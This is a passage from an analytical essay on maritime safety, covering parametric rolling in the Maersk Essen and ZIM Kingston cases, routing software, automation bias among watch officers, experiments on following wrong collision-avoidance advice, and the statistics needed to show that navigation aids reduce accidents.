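Weathernews never mentioned parametric rolling in its messages, and the crew's request form didn't include it. The company had software that could estimate the risk, but it used a roll period of 28.4 seconds, while engineers in Hamburg calculated 42.8. Those roll periods give dangerous encounter periods of about 14 and 21 seconds respectively. The board calculated that the ship was meeting waves every 18 to 22 seconds. In a report after the accident, Weathernews still rated the risk as high, but the board could not establish whether anyone had made that assessment during the voyage.

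Even with a good roll period, the result depends heavily on the forecast. After the accident, Maersk gave the crew a spreadsheet that marks a speed as risky when the encounter period is within about 10 per cent of the dangerous value. Applying its formula to the ship's course and loading that morning gives these ranges:

| Wave period | Risky speeds |
|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 12 to 18 knots |
| 15 seconds | 10 to 17 knots |
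| 16 seconds | 8 to 15 knots |
| 18 seconds | 2 to 12 knots |

Even with hindsight, two analysts put the swell period at 15 seconds and one put it at 18. A forecaster would probably do no better. Allowing for any swell period from 14 to 18 seconds rules out every speed from 2 to 18 knots, so the program would have to suggest a different course as well.

The board found no connection between the master's refusal to speed up and the rolling, because Weathernews's advice concerned high waves. That is fair to the master, who had no reason to think 11 knots was dangerous and could reasonably reject advice that was not about rolling. But speed helped determine the encounter period, and the recommended 18 knots may have been safer because it was just outside the risky range for 15-second waves.

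### Limits and penalties

Routing software can weigh danger against other factors or set a limit on it. An early program, described in *Operational Optimal Ship Routing Using a Hybrid Parallel Genetic Algorithm* (2008), combined voyage time and a measure of safety in a single weighted score. Precioso and colleagues similarly use a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over 7 metres in wave height or 20 metres per second in wind speed.

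Penalising routes that pass through waves above 7 metres usually keeps ships out of them. On the great circle, 18 per cent of Atlantic departures and 33 per cent of Pacific ones met such waves, compared with only about 1 per cent on the optimised routes. But with sails in the Pacific, four departures still exceeded the limit, one by 2.2 metres and one for 48 hours. Avoiding those waves would have taken so much energy that the program selected the penalised routes instead. Precioso and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit would need a hard rule or a different departure time.

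With a hard limit, the program rejects any route that breaks it, however much fuel the route saves. If a storm closes in around a ship already at sea, every remaining route may break the limit. The master then needs the least dangerous one, with a clear warning that it breaks the limit. The search needs other limits too. A few segments of the optimised routes required the ship almost to stop, and others to make 23 knots, because the program had no speed limits. None of the routes crossed land, but the final check used a coastline map, which would not show a shoal.

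A penalty learned from past voyages could also be too low if the ship had met similar waves without an accident. Days before the accident, the *Maersk Essen* had come through waves of 5 to 7 metres with only an occasional heavy roll. The master took this as evidence that the ship could handle 6 metres, and a model trained on the ship's records might well predict the same. A physical rule about encounter periods needs no examples of accidents, although it does need the correct roll period and a realistic range of wave periods. Other Maersk ships already had routing software that checked for resonance along the planned route, but the *Maersk Essen*'s licence didn't include that module.

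### What a master can check

The case for treating routing as low-risk is that the master knows the ship, usually has hours to study a plan and can refuse it. Even the MASS Code keeps a human master responsible. The master's review is a good safeguard against many hazards, because a master can compare the track with a chart and a storm map to see whether it looks sensible. Rolling is harder to judge this way because it depends on a calculation that the plan may not show.

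Experience can even be misleading. In October 2021, the container ship *ZIM Kingston* slowed to its minimum speed on the way to Vancouver because its berth was not ready, but still arrived about three days early. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297*, the master stopped the engine, let the ship drift and watched how it behaved. Over the first four hours it never rolled more than 10 degrees, and several other container ships were waiting nearby. When an anchorage became free that afternoon, the master decided to keep drifting. About five hours later, the ship rolled 36 degrees and lost 109 containers.

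The owner had given the crew no procedures or tools for judging the risk. IMO's guidance had not changed in more than 17 years and treated parametric rolling as a heavy-weather problem, but scale-model tests produced it in waves of only 2.6 metres. The Danish investigators also found the guidance impractical because it tells crews to time the ship's natural roll in calm water, where a ship doesn't roll.

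Masters have also had to make decisions with poor information in more obvious storms. After the *Svendborg Maersk* lost 517 containers in the Bay of Biscay in 2014, investigators cited the master's decisions "based on limited data", according to gCaptain.

The investigators did not blame learned software for the *Maersk Essen* and *ZIM Kingston* losses, and better routing can keep ships out of high waves. But the master's approval keeps the risk of routing low only for dangers the master can recognise in the plan. For other dangers, the company has to put the ship's limits into the route search and tell the master which dangers the program has checked. Linington (2022) reports that the Danish board wants companies and authorities to develop more reliable onboard warning tools. One possibility is a motion sensor that detects the start of parametric rolling. It would help when the wave forecast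 is wrong, but would leave little time to act.

The program must also check the plan the master follows. The *Maersk Essen*'s master accepted the new course but not the new speed, and told Weathernews so. Weathernews's next plan, sent just over an hour before the containers fell, still assumed 13.5 knots and the old arrival date. Precioso and colleagues' program can compute an ocean route in less than a minute, so a service could easily recalculate after every such change and warn the master if the new speed was dangerous.

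## Whether the officer on watch catches the system's mistakes

A master can spend an hour checking a route, but an officer of the watch may have only minutes to realise that the system has missed a boat or suggested a wrong turn. Owners, engineers and regulators all rely on the officer to catch these mistakes. Owners fit cameras expecting someone to keep looking out of the window, engineers set detection targets on the assumption that a lookout is also watching, and the MASS Code requires that people be able to override the software.

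How much the officer adds depends on whether the officer and the system miss the same things. If the officer notices every alert but overlooks a share *q* of the boats the system misses, and the system misses a share *m* of all boats, then a share *mq* of all boats goes unnoticed. Suppose an officer overlooks 20 per cent of boats without any aid. With a detector that misses 5 per cent, 1 per cent of boats go unnoticed if the officer looks out just as carefully as before. If the officer relies on the screen and overlooks 60 per cent of the boats missing from it, 3 per cent go unnoticed, which is still far better than 20. But if the detector misses 30 per cent of kayaks and the officer overlooks 80 per cent of those, 24 per cent go unnoticed, and the ship would be safer without the detector.

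### The *Royal Majesty*

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, can lead an officer to overlook a danger because no alert sounded, or to follow advice that other evidence contradicts.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the classic example at sea. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and signalled the change only with a brief beep and small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the dead-reckoned positions, which took no account of wind or current. By the following night the ship was 17 nautical miles off course, and it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket.

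The officers plotted the position regularly, but always from the same GPS. A separate radio positioning system on board would have revealed the error, but they didn't compare the two. One officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where the chart led them to expect one, and assumed it was the right buoy. Another never saw the next buoy but, because the GPS showed the ship on track, told the master that they had. American investigators blamed over-reliance on the automated bridge, along with poor training and poor equipment design.

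Modern receivers warn much more clearly when they lose the satellite signal. But officers using any equipment could explain away evidence that the display is wrong, as these officers did.

### When nobody is checking

In several accidents that investigators and courts dealt with in 2025 and 2026, nobody was keeping a proper watch.

The 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground near Trondheim in May 2025 at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. Schuler's *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (2025) reports that the second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch. The officer also said no alarm had sounded. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that inspectors found the watch alarm switched off. This alarm sounds if the officer has not pressed a button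 or moved about for a set time, usually 3 to 12 minutes, and then alerts other officers.

The watch alarm was also off on the cargo ship *Kairit* when its chief officer fell asleep off southern Sweden, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by MSIU, Malta's marine accident investigators. The chief officer had sent the other person on watch on a safety round. When the master came to the bridge at 06:50, the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. Other alarms were ringing, but the chief officer was still asleep. An extra alert from a machine-learning system would probably not have woken the chief officer either.

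The container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the Humber at 16 knots in March 2025, killing a seaman, Mark Pernia. Prosecutors said the ship had been on a collision course for more than 30 minutes, according to DW, and that the tanker had been visible to the naked eye for 12 of those, according to Central FM's *Russian captain Vladimir Motin jailed for six years after deadly tanker collision*. At 16 knots, 12 minutes implies visibility of 3.2 nautical miles, but the interim accident report gave a range of 0.25 to 2 miles in the area, according to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*. In that range, the tanker would have been visible for between one minute and seven and a half. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout, which the *Solong* would have needed even more if visibility was that poor.

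In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge (Baker, 2026) concluded that the master had failed to identify the risk of collision and had routinely sailed with the watch alarm off. But the judge made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the accident. That caution seems right, because a watch alarm checks only that someone on the bridge is active, and an officer who is awake but not looking ahead can keep resetting it. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB, 2025) set out to examine a wider range of causes, including fatigue, manning and the use of the area as an anchorage.

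Fatigue contributed to other cases. In July 2024, the second mate of the tanker *Hafnia Nile* had slept only about two hours in the previous day and a half. The mate left the wheelhouse in busy waters to write reports that could have waited until the next day, according to The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026). The watch had seen the anchored tanker *Ceres I* from more than 6 miles away and assumed there was little danger. The ships collided, and one person died. In 2022, the *Commodore Goodwill* hit a fishing boat, killing three people. Investigators blamed shift patterns that deprived the crew of sleep, and a habit of not making lookouts part of the bridge team, according to Davies's *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (2026).

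These accounts show that a safety case can't assume an attentive officer at every hour. Tired officers are most likely to lapse at night, when cameras also perform worst, so officer and camera are likely to fail at the same time. The accounts are not evidence that officers trust learned aids too much, because none of them lists such an aid as a cause.

Even an officer who is awake may stop responding to alarms if most need no action, a problem called alarm fatigue. The crews who silenced chart alarms near ports are an example. A crew can also receive too many genuine alarms at once. When the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm in 2019, the crew in the engine control room had to deal with up to 1,000 alarms, according to *Viking Sky near-grounding report* (Linington, 2024).

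Officers can also lose skills when a machine does the work. In *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, navigators on two ships described moving from hands-on work to a backup role. Some let the automatic system dock a 1,400-ton ship, though one complained that it could "do weird things". The interviews show that officers get less practice, but they don't measure how much worse officers become at docking by hand.

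As the software improves, its mistakes become harder for the officer to catch. Suppose an officer receives five recommendations a week from a system that is wrong once in 200. On average, the officer will see one bad recommendation in 40 weeks at sea, and so will get almost no practice at recognising them.

### Students who followed bad advice

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) measured how often people follow wrong advice about avoiding a collision. Their participants were psychology students working online, not navigators.

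In the first experiment, 72 students each worked through 40 simplified encounters between two ships. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to respond. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn. The students knew it was imperfect, but not how often it failed. They followed its correct turn advice 72 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, so they could hardly tell correct advice from wrong.

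The second experiment, with 56 students, used a version of Caskade that was wrong in 8 of the 32 encounters. The students did somewhat better, following 75 per cent of the correct advice and 57 per cent of the wrong advice. Half of them also saw a figure for Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, but this didn't help. Those who saw it followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice and the others 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

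This does not prove that showing confidence is useless, because the figures on the screen were a poor guide to how often Caskade was right:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Caskade's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but the confidence it displayed varied by at most 15. A student who saw a confidence of 67 per cent for one encounter and 77 per cent for another had little reason to treat them differently. Displaying the true accuracy figures might have worked better.

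The wrong advice may also have been fairly harmless. Pharmer and colleagues defined the best turn by safety, efficiency and the collision rules together. In the second experiment, students who followed the wrong advice passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who rejected it passed 21 pixels away. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people agree with an aid than of how often they would let it cause a collision.

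In the first experiment, the students knew that Caskade took the collision rules into account. They followed its correct advice to turn left, against the rules they had learned, 61 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, with a version that ignored the rules, the figure was 48 per cent. Pharmer and colleagues count this as an improvement because a left turn was the best choice in those encounters. But the result is more worrying for ships, because an officer who believes that the software has already considered the rules may also be more willing to follow a wrong turn across another ship's bow.

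The students' trust in Caskade explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it. A survey in which officers say they trust a product is therefore weak evidence of whether they will follow its advice.

### Whether explanations help navigators

Many designers hope that transparency, which lets officers see how a system reached its advice, will help them catch more of its mistakes. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved people's accuracy with automation and moderately improved their speed. The evidence from ships is thinner. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) could include only 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, although their review covered all safety-critical fields.

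Van de Merwe's team then ran its own experiment. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes how the team used a model of how people process information to design displays with added layers of information about the system's reasoning, and developed realistic traffic situations for testing them. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* reports the experiment, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision-avoidance system was showing them. Transparency affected the navigators' task performance and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. It had no effect on mental workload, according to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which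 recommends giving operators insight into the system's reasoning.

These results from real navigators are encouraging, but understanding a display is only part of catching its mistakes. An officer could understand why the system recommends a turn and still not notice that the system has failed to detect a kayak.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the added layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Officers could therefore become less likely to step in when using a display they like.

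*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* asked four experienced officers to judge recorded encounters. The screen showed the proposed track, the original route and an alternative, with a short text explaining the software's choice. All four accepted the proposals in the two simple encounters. In one encounter with several ships, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a different manoeuvre, even though that manoeuvre would break a collision rule. The officers found the explanations useful, especially in complex traffic, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. The experiment did not measure reaction time, since the officers could pause and rewind the video. Only four officers took part, and some of their approval may have been enthusiasm for a new kind of display.

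The way the software chooses its explanations is a more serious concern. Each track's score is a sum of costs, one for each aim. For a proposed track *A* and an alternative *B*, the display explains the choice by the aim

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i \,\big[f_i(B) - f_i(A)\big]$$

where *f*ᵢ is the cost for aim *i*. This picks out the aim on which the proposal beats the alternative by most. Suppose the proposal costs 2 for collision risk, 4 for the collision rules and 3 for leaving the route, and the alternative costs 7, 1 and 2. The proposal wins by 9 to 10. The officer sees that it has a lower collision risk, but not that the alternative follows the rules better.

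An explanation like this can only support the proposal. The software calculates the explanation from the same tracks as the proposal, so a false AIS position would produce a false but convincing explanation. To help an officer catch mistakes, the display should also show the best reason against the proposal and which sensor each position came from.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships. It concludes that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust, and repeats an earlier complaint that most design guidelines come from experience instead of experiments. It proposes a display that adjusts the amount of explanation to the danger and the operator's workload. That might solve the workload problem,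 but the operator would also have to notice the display's own mistakes.

### From a late alert to a completed turn

Checking takes time, and a late alert may not leave enough. In the earlier crossing example, two ships making 15 knots will collide unless the northbound ship turns. Suppose its officer receives an alert and decides to turn 40 degrees to starboard. Plausible times for a large ship are:

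| Step | Time taken | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and reach the display | 20 s | 0 min 20 s |
| Find the other ship by eye and radar, and take two compass bearings | 2 min | 2 min 20 s |
| Check the chart and other traffic, and choose a turn | 1 min 20 s | 3 min 40 s |
| Change to hand steering and order the turn | 20 s | 4 min |
| Wait for the ship to start swinging | 20 s | 4 min 20 s |
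| Turn 40 degrees at 30 degrees a minute | 1 min 20 s | 5 min 40 s |

A gradual turn has about the same effect as an instant one made halfway through, which here is five minutes after the alert. The ships close at 21.2 knots, or 0.354 nautical miles a minute. If the alert comes *T* minutes before the collision, they will therefore pass at about

$$\mathrm{CPA} \approx 0.354\,(T-5)\,\sin 20^\circ \approx 0.12\,(T-5)\ \text{miles}$$

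If the alert comes 12 minutes ahead, the ships pass about 0.8 nautical miles apart, and passing a mile apart takes more than 13 minutes' warning. With six minutes' warning, they pass 0.12 miles (about 220 metres) apart, which is less than the length of many container ships.

If the officer with six minutes' warning turned at once, without checking the other ship, the chart or other traffic, the ships would pass about half a mile apart. Obeying a late alert without checking it can therefore be safer, if the alert is right. An officer who learns this will check less, and will also follow late alerts that are wrong. A supplier that relies on the officer to catch errors should have to show that its alerts usually come early enough for the officer to check them.

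On the *Hafnia Nile*, no advice could have made up for the lost time. The second mate returned to the wheelhouse at 06:01, saw how close the other tanker was and put the rudder hard to starboard, but the ship hit the other tanker's anchor chain at 06:02.

### Remedies

The accidents suggest improving rest and manning first. MSIU's recommendations after the *Kairit* incident concern fatigue and manning, and a second person on the bridge would have helped on most of the ships described here. An extra person costs more than a software update, which may be why companies prefer the software.

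Many engineers favour showing users how uncertain a system is. *Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* (2020) argues that users must know a system's limits, and that decision support can do harm even when crew size stays the same. Both points are sensible, but the Caskade experiment suggests that a percentage beside each recommendation is not enough. An officer might get more use from a specific warning, such as "no radar echo at this position", because it indicates what to check. Suppliers would need to test this with navigators.

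Another remedy is to give one alert per situation. If the radar, the AIS display and a camera system that uses machine learning all detect the same approaching ship, the officer should hear one alarm and see which sensors agree. Alarm overload on the *Viking Sky* and in the eastern Mediterranean grounding shows that crews need something like this, but it doesn't show that merging alerts would solve the problem. Merging also adds a risk, because software that wrongly matches a kayak to a buoy may suppress the only alert about the kayak. The officer should therefore be able to open the combined alert and see each sensor's report.

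Companies could also train officers with a system that is sometimes wrong. Tsipursky's *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* proposes an exercise in which the tool gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation. The trainee has to explain what the summary claims, what evidence would confirm or contradict it, what remains unknown, and when to call the officer or master in charge. This directly addresses the *Royal Majesty* problem, but nobody has tested it yet. A trainee who knows that the exercise is about a faulty tool will also be unusually suspicious, so it would be better to put the error into an ordinary simulator session without warning, and to repeat this months later to see whether the lesson lasted.

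The students knew that Caskade made mistakes and saw a score after every encounter, but they still followed its wrong advice more than half the time. This is a reason not to expect too much from brief training. Trained navigators have far more knowledge to check advice against, and may do much better.

### Against an unaided watch

A system that officers sometimes trust too much could still be better than none, because unaided officers make serious mistakes too. In its annual report for 2024, MAIB found no sign that collisions and groundings of merchant ships were declining. According to Pinsent Masons, MAIB saw "a need to radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age".

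Two MAIB investigations show the mistakes an aid would have to correct. In October 2023, the cargo ships *Verity* and *Polesie* collided in the North Sea, and five people died. The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision* (2026) says that both watchkeepers accepted a dangerously close pass although they had room to manoeuvre, and acted too late. In April 2024, the tanker *Apache* sank the fishing boat *Serinah* in the Firth of Clyde. Baird Maritime's *Assumptions led to tanker and trawler collision in Firth of Clyde* reports that the boat was visible on the tanker's radar at 4.4 miles and that the second officer watched it by eye. At 15:00, with the vessels 0.8 miles apart, the officers were discussing whether the boat would try to cross their bow. They began tracking it on radar at 15:02, and the vessels collided a minute later.

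The *Apache*'s crew had already seen the *Serinah*, so a camera that detects boats would have added little. Software that recommended an early turn might have prevented either collision, but only if the officers had accepted the recommendation, and people who are comfortable with a close pass may well dismiss an alert about one.

A simulator trial could compare watches kept with and without an advisory system. Qualified officers would stand full-length watches, some of them after midnight, and all would face the same few dangerous encounters among long quiet periods. The system would give correct advice in all but one of these encounters, because officers would be on their guard after the first mistake. The organisers would record when the officer noticed the danger, when the ship began to turn, how far apart the ships passed, and how many needless turns the officer made.

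Each officer provides only one result with wrong advice, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of unaided officers fail to avoid a dangerous pass, compared with 40 per cent of those given wrong advice. The trial would need about 80 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, whereas Van de Merwe and colleagues had 34 in total.

The organisers would then have to weight the results by how often the advice is wrong at sea. If the share of wrong advice is *e*, the aided officers' overall failure rate is

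$$F_{\text{aided}} = (1-e)\,F_{\text{right}} + e\,F_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the advice is wrong in 5 per cent of encounters, and the failure rate is 40 per cent with wrong advice and 5 per cent with correct advice, the overall failure rate is 6.75 per cent. This is much lower than the unaided rate of 20 per cent, even though wrong advice doubles the failure rate in the encounters where it occurs. If correct advice reduced the failure rate only to 19 per cent, the overall rate would be about 20 per cent, and the aid would bring no benefit.

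Half of the aided officers should be new to the system, and the other half should have used it at sea for at least six months. New users may be more careful than usual, and a short trial would end before they came to rely on the system too much or lost skill. If the experienced users caught far fewer of the errors, a company would have reason to run unannounced drills for as long as it used the system.

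## How much evidence would show that accidents have become rarer

A simulator can show whether an aid helps officers avoid dangerous passes, but owners and regulators also want to know whether ships that carry it have fewer accidents. Answering that requires counting collisions and groundings at sea. A single company seldom has enough of them to draw a conclusion, and public records leave many out.

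### How often ships collide and run aground

The best current figures come from insurers. Cefor, the association of Nordic marine insurers, recorded 15,591 claims over 97,543 ship-years from 2020 to 2024 (a ship-year is one ship insured for one year). Collisions made up 8.7 per cent of the claims and groundings 7.8 per cent, or about 1.4 and 1.2 claims per 100 ship-years, many of them minor.

Bužančić Primorac and Parunov (2016), in *Review of statistical data on ship accidents*, collected older rates for particular types of ship:

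| Ships and years | Accident | Rate per 100 ship-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cefor, all types, 2020–2024 | Collision claim | 1.4 |
| Cefor, all types, 2020–2024 | Grounding claim | 1.2 |
| Cefor, all types, 2025 | Collision, contact or grounding claim above USD 500,000 | 0.63 |
| Greek cargo ships, 1995–2005 | Grounding | 1.4 |
| Greek tankers, 1995–2005 | Grounding | 0.7 |
| Mid-sized oil tankers, 1990–2003 | Collision | 0.44 |
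| Mid-sized oil tankers, 1990–2003 | Collision or contact that breaches the hull | 0.12 |

Differences in collision claims between ship types partly reflect where the ships sail. In The Swedish Club's *Navigational Claims* (2020), roll-on/roll-off ships, which carry vehicles, made up 3 per cent of the insured fleet but 9 per cent of collision claims, while bulk carriers made up 35 per cent of the fleet and 27 per cent of the claims. The insurer points out that roll-on/roll-off ships call at port more often, and that most of the collisions it covered happened in or near ports. Roll-on/roll-off ships might therefore have no more collision claims per port call than other ships.

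Public databases miss most accidents. Dugan and Utne (2023), in *Evaluating differences between maritime accident databases*, compared US Coast Guard records for 2014 to 2021 with two databases that researchers often use. Of the 275 collisions the Coast Guard recorded, the commercial IHS database held 20 and IMO's database held three. IHS covered serious accidents better, with 24 per cent of the collisions and 63 per cent of the groundings that the Coast Guard classed as serious. These shares may be slightly too low, because Dugan and Utne matched records by ship and date and would have counted an accident with the wrong date as missing.

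Insurers' figures also suggest large gaps in worldwide collision counts. Allianz Commercial (2026) counted 260 collisions worldwide in a year. Cefor's members insure, wholly or partly, just under a third of merchant ships above 1,000 gross tonnage, but they received about 270 collision claims in an average year. One collision can produce two claims, but the world total must still be well above 260.

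In *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole estimated how many accidents were missing partly by capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one list has 100 accidents, another has 60, and 30 are on both. The second list includes 30 per cent of the accidents on the first, so if the lists are independent, it should include about 30 per cent of all accidents, which puts the total at about 200. Serious accidents tend to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. According to Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala, Hassel and colleagues estimated that the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish authorities heard of between 13 and 94 per cent of accidents.

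A before-and-after comparison could still work if reporting stayed equally poor. But if crews reported 30 per cent of their accidents before a system arrived and 40 per cent afterwards, a real fall of a quarter would look like no change. A camera that records every manoeuvre could easily raise the reporting rate in this way, because it makes a scrape harder to hide. The Swedish Club describes a night collision in the Baltic after which the officer on one of the ships first insisted by radio that it had only been a near miss.

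Databases can show opposite trends for the same year. Cefor's *Ocean Hull Report 2025* describes an extraordinary drop in the frequency of claims in 2020. EMSA's figures for EU-flag ships, which Maritime Cyprus reproduces, show 125 casualties and incidents per 1,000 ships that year, the highest rate from 2014 to 2021. The two organisations count different ships and events, but a company that chose its source after seeing the results could report either trend.

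### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has no accidents of some kind in *n* ship-years. If the true rate is *λ* per ship-year and accidents are independent, the chance of this is *e*^(−*λn*). The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time is therefore

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* ship-years without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The figure of 59 boats in the earlier safety case came from almost the same calculation.

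If the 139 ships in Orca AI's latest fleet study had no collisions for a year, that would show only that their collision rate was below 2.2 per cent a year. The ordinary rate of collision claims is 1.4 per cent a year, so an ordinary fleet of that size would have no collision claims in about one year out of seven.

If 1,200 ships, roughly the number that Orca AI says use its system, went a year without an incident of a given kind, that would put the annual rate below 0.25 per cent. This would be impressive for navigational claims above USD 500,000, since an ordinary fleet of that size would have seven or eight. It would mean little for collisions that breach a tanker's hull, since the expected number is only one or two.

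A regulator also could not sensibly require a record with no hull breaches. Showing that the breach rate is below 0.06 per cent, half the old tanker rate, would take 5,000 ship-years without a breach. A fleet that really had halved the rate would still have a 95 per cent chance of at least one breach in that time, and so of failing the test.

### Showing that the rate has halved

A comparison of ships with and without the system can allow for some accidents in both groups. Let *λ*₁ be the rate without it and *λ*₂ the rate with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

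$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

ship-years. If the system halves the rate, this reduces to 47/*λ*₁, which means waiting until the ships without it have had about 47 accidents and the others about 24. The table gives the ship-years needed in each group, with the time that 1,200 ships would take to supply them in brackets.

| Accident counted | To detect a halving | To detect a fall of a quarter |
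|---|---|---|
| Any collision claim | 3,400 (3 years) | 16,000 (13 years) |
| Navigational claim above USD 500,000 | 7,500 (6 years) | 35,000 (29 years) |
| Tanker collision or contact that breaches the hull | 40,000 (33 years) | 185,000 (154 years) |

Evidence from ship losses would take even longer to collect. Dry Cargo International's *INTERCARGO highlights progress and priorities in bulk carrier safety* reports that 17 large bulk carriers were lost in the ten years to 2025, from all causes. At that rate, the world's fleet of large bulk carriers would take almost 28 years to lose 47 ships.

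If an insurer already knows the ordinary rate from tens of thousands of other ships, it needs only a little over half as many ship-years of data from the equipped ships. For claims above USD 500,000, this cuts the wait for enough evidence from about six years to three and a half.

A study needs much more time if it counts accidents that the technology does not affect. About 70 per cent of The Swedish Club's collisions happened in ports, anchorages, rivers and other congested waters, often with several officers on the bridge. If a camera halved collisions everywhere else but made no difference in those waters, total collisions would fall by only 15 per cent, and a study of 1,200 ships would need about 39 years to show it. If the researchers decided beforehand to count only collisions outside congested waters, they would need about nine years.

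Any estimate of a system's effect would also have to allow for accident rates that change without it. Allianz Commercial counted an average of 111 total losses a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025, a fall of 37 per cent. *Statistical Analysis of Accidents and Review of Safety Level of Passenger Ships* (Eliopoulou, Alissafaki and Papanikolaou, 2023) also found that serious accidents on passenger ships had become considerably less frequent. Cefor's rate of navigational claims above USD 500,000 fell from 0.73 per cent in 2016 to 0.53 in 2018, then rose to 0.70 by 2023. An owner who bought a system in 2016 could by 2018 have credited it with a 27 per cent improvement that insured ships in general also had.

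A company fitting the system to 100 ships over two years could avoid much of this problem by choosing the order at random. The ships still waiting would then be a fair comparison group, facing the same weather, trade and company rules. Randomizing the order would cost almost nothing, but 100 ships would be far too few to compare collisions. Several companies would have to run the trial together, or the company would have to count events more common than collisions.

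### Counting close encounters instead

Close encounters are much more common. To treat them as a measure of safety, researchers have to assume something about how often they end in a collision:

$$\text{collisions} = \text{close encounters} \times \text{chance that each ends in a collision}$$

Suppose encounters fall by 52 per cent, as in Orca AI's study. Collisions fall by the same proportion only if the chance of a collision in each encounter stays the same. If that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,800, the number of collisions doesn't change. The chance could rise if the alerts mostly prevented passes that were harmless anyway, or if officers began to look out of the window less.

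Orca AI's published studies count close encounters but do not compare them with later collisions. Insurers could use AIS archives to test whether ships with more close encounters also have more collisions. Cefor's database covers about 20,000 ships a year, so each quarter of that fleet has around 70 collision claims annually. If the quarter with the most close encounters had twice the collision rate of the quarter with the fewest, one year of claims would probably reveal it. Insurers would have to compare ships in similar trades, because busy waters produce more encounters and more collisions. They should then check whether ships whose encounters fell also had fewer claims, since suppliers are in effect promising that fewer encounters will mean fewer collisions.

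Extreme-value statistics is a more ambitious way to use the same data. Researchers fit a curve to the closest passes and extend it to the distance at which ships touch. Suppose 10,000 passes are within 0.5 nautical miles, 1,000 within 0.4 and 100 within 0.3. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each 0.1-mile step, there should be one pass within 0.1 miles, measured between the ships' centres, which for two large ships is roughly a collision. If it falls eightfold at each step from 10,000, there should be 2.4. A modest change in the curve therefore more than doubles the estimate.

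The method also assumes that collisions are an extreme version of ordinary close passes, but many are not. An officer who is awake usually keeps some minimum distance, while a ship whose officer is asleep may pass at any distance, including zero. If 20 such passes were added to the example, spread evenly over the half mile, they would add only 12 to the 100 passes within 0.3 miles, an increase that is hard to tell from chance. But they would add four collisions to the one that the curve predicted. An aid that made alert officers keep further away would lower the predicted number of collisions but might not prevent those four.

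Researchers could check this method by fitting the curve to five years of traffic in each of several busy straits and predicting the collisions in the next five. They would have to publish the predictions first. Success would support the method only for the kinds of collision that happened in those straits.

### Simulations weighted by real traffic

A simulator can produce as many collisions as its users have time for. To turn the results into an accident rate, they multiply the chance of collision in each kind of encounter by how often a ship meets that kind at sea:

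$$\lambda = \sum_i e_i\,p_i$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the number of encounters of type *i* in a ship-year, and *p*ᵢ is the simulated chance that one ends in a collision. Suppose a ship has 1,000 ordinary encounters a year, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of collision, and one encounter with a ship that breaks the rules, with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The expected total is 0.0015 collisions a year, a third of it from the rule-breaking ship. If there are actually four such encounters a year, the total doubles.

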